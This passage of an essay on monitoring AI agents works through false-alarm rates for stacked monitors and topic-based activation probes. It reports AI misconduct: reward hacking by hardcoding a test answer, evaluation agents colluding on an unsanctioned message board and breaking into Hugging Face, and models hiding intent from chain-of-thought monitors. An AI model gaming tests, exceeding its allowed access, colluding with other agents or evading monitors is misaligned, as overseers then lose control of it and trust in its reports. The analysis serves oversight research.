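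The same result follows from multiplying odds. Before any monitoring, the odds that a session is off-task are 100 to 999,900, or about 1 to 9,999. An alarm multiplies these odds by the monitor's detection rate divided by its false-alarm rate, which is 0.90/0.01 = 90 for the first monitor and 0.95/0.01 = 95 for the second. The final odds are

(1/9,999) × 90 × 95 ≈ 0.86

or about 46 real alarms in every 100. If only 10 sessions in a million were off-task, the odds would be ten times lower, and about 8 alarms in 100 would be real. The second monitor would not do much better than the first if it had to work alone. It would catch 95 of the 100 off-task sessions, but it would also flag 9,999 honest ones and would have to read all million sessions.

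The calculation optimistically assumes that the two monitors err independently, so the second is no more likely to flag a legitimate session if the first has wrongly flagged it. But a probe and a language model that reads the transcript may both wrongly flag an invoice for rat poison. If the second monitor kept 20% of the first one's false alarms instead of 1%, about 2,000 would remain, and only 4% of all remaining alarms would be real. Anthropic's arrangement adds some dependence because it uses the probe's score again in the final decision, though this may still produce better decisions than ignoring the probe.

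Measured rates for cyber misuse give a different balance between false alarms and missed requests. Suppose a million isolated requests, 100 of them harmful, went first to the probe that Alfano and colleagues built, at its stricter setting, and then to the language model Kimi K3. The rates given earlier for each, again assuming independence, would leave about 39 real alarms and 26 false ones. Reviewers could easily handle 65 alarms, but 61 harmful requests would get through.

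So a system with several stages seems able to keep false alarms to a tolerable number, provided that the later stages correct the earlier ones' mistakes. The tolerable number also depends on what happens after an alarm. When OpenAI's monitor for misaligned agents pauses a conversation, users of some products can review what the agent did and decide whether to continue. False alarms of that sort would matter far less than the same number of wrongly closed accounts.

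### Broad knowledge for a narrow task

It is harder to keep false alarms rare when the authorised work can involve any subject, as translation can. Drexler expected that dividing the knowledge a translator needs into clean domains would be inefficient. A part of the system that translates chemistry textbooks would benefit from knowing mathematics, and a part for the history of chemistry would need both chemistry and history. He thought developers would draw these boundaries for efficiency, not to restrict what each part could do.

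A list of permitted topics for a model that translates documents would have to include nearly everything, and a list of forbidden topics would raise an alarm whenever someone asked for a translation of a toxicology paper. The skill stays the same across topics, so the natural rule would be to permit any topic as long as the model is only translating. But nobody has shown that a monitor can reliably recognise translation in ordinary work.

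An overseer could instead let the permitted list depend on the input. A translator has reason to think about poisons when working on a toxicology paper, but not when working on a hotel brochure. Similarly, pesticides would be on the invoice agent's list only while it was handling a pesticide maker's bill. An alarm would then mean that the model was thinking about something that neither its instructions nor its material called for. Some false alarms would remain, since a good translator might think of a law or a historical event that a text only alludes to. The rule would also fail if the material contained instructions that diverted the agent from its task, because the subject of those instructions would count as permitted. A detector of task drift could cover that case.

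### Misconduct within the permitted domain

A list of topics doesn't help detect misconduct that involves the same subjects as the assigned work. Suppose a coding agent has to repair a function that squares numbers, and a test checks that the function returns 49 for 7. An honest agent corrects the arithmetic, while a dishonest one adds a line that returns 49 for 7 and leaves the function broken for other inputs. Both agents reason about Python, squares and tests, and both pass the test. Researchers call the dishonest agent's approach reward hacking, because the agent satisfies the measure of success without doing the work.

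The best-known recent case also took place inside the permitted domain. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Because hacking was the agents' assigned work, any list of permitted topics for the evaluation would have had to include cybersecurity. A monitor that reported "cybersecurity" would have been right about every agent, so its reports would not have distinguished the agents that misbehaved from those that did nothing wrong.

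More specific topic readings might have worked better. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Solving a security challenge doesn't require thinking about the scoring system or a message board for other agents, so either topic could have stood out against a model of normal runs. That model would have had to be fitted to runs without this behavior, because if hundreds of agents had behaved this way in those runs too, the scoring system would have looked like a normal topic.

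*Path to Astra* states that OpenAI believes, based on retrospective testing, that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. That does not show that a topic reading would have been enough, because a cybersecurity classifier would also have flagged the honest runs, and a later stage would have had to tell them apart from the attack. The attack was unauthorised largely because of its target, and an overseer can check which machines an agent contacts without reading its activations. OpenAI has since strengthened network isolation for its higher-risk research workloads.

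OpenAI warns that a user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and tools into a harmful workflow. Each session might then match its sanctioned scope even though the work as a whole is unauthorised. OpenAI therefore also looks for patterns in an account's behaviour, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits together, and can restrict the account. A topic monitor could help detect such patterns by recording what each session was about, even when no single reading justified an alarm.

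The assumption that unsanctioned work involves different topics is much more reliable for some threats than for others. It holds well when someone uses a billing assistant to get help with a weapon, or when an invoice agent looks for passwords. It often fails when an agent cheats at its assigned task, and an overseer then needs a way to detect the conduct itself.

OpenAI's misalignment monitor for GPT-6 Astra, for example, reviews the agent's chain of thought and actions alongside the conversation for signs that the agent is acting outside the user's intended instructions, such as by transferring sensitive data without authorisation or making destructive changes the user did not request. This comes close to comparing the work directly with its sanctioned scope, but it relies heavily on the text. OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain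 of thought. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the next version's system card, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

Activation probes can target conduct too. Goodfire's reward-hacking monitors, from September 2026, are meant to detect when an agent is gaming its measure of success, whatever the subject of the work. In the coding example, such a monitor should flag only the dishonest agent, even though a topic monitor would give both agents the same label. A topic monitor could catch an agent that drifts into giving sincere tax advice, but a reward-hacking monitor would not, because that agent isn't hacking any reward. An overseer who worries about both problems therefore needs both monitors.

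Training a model against a monitor can make the monitor's readings unreliable, whatever it detects. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that models learned to hide their intent when researchers penalised the "bad thoughts" in their reasoning.
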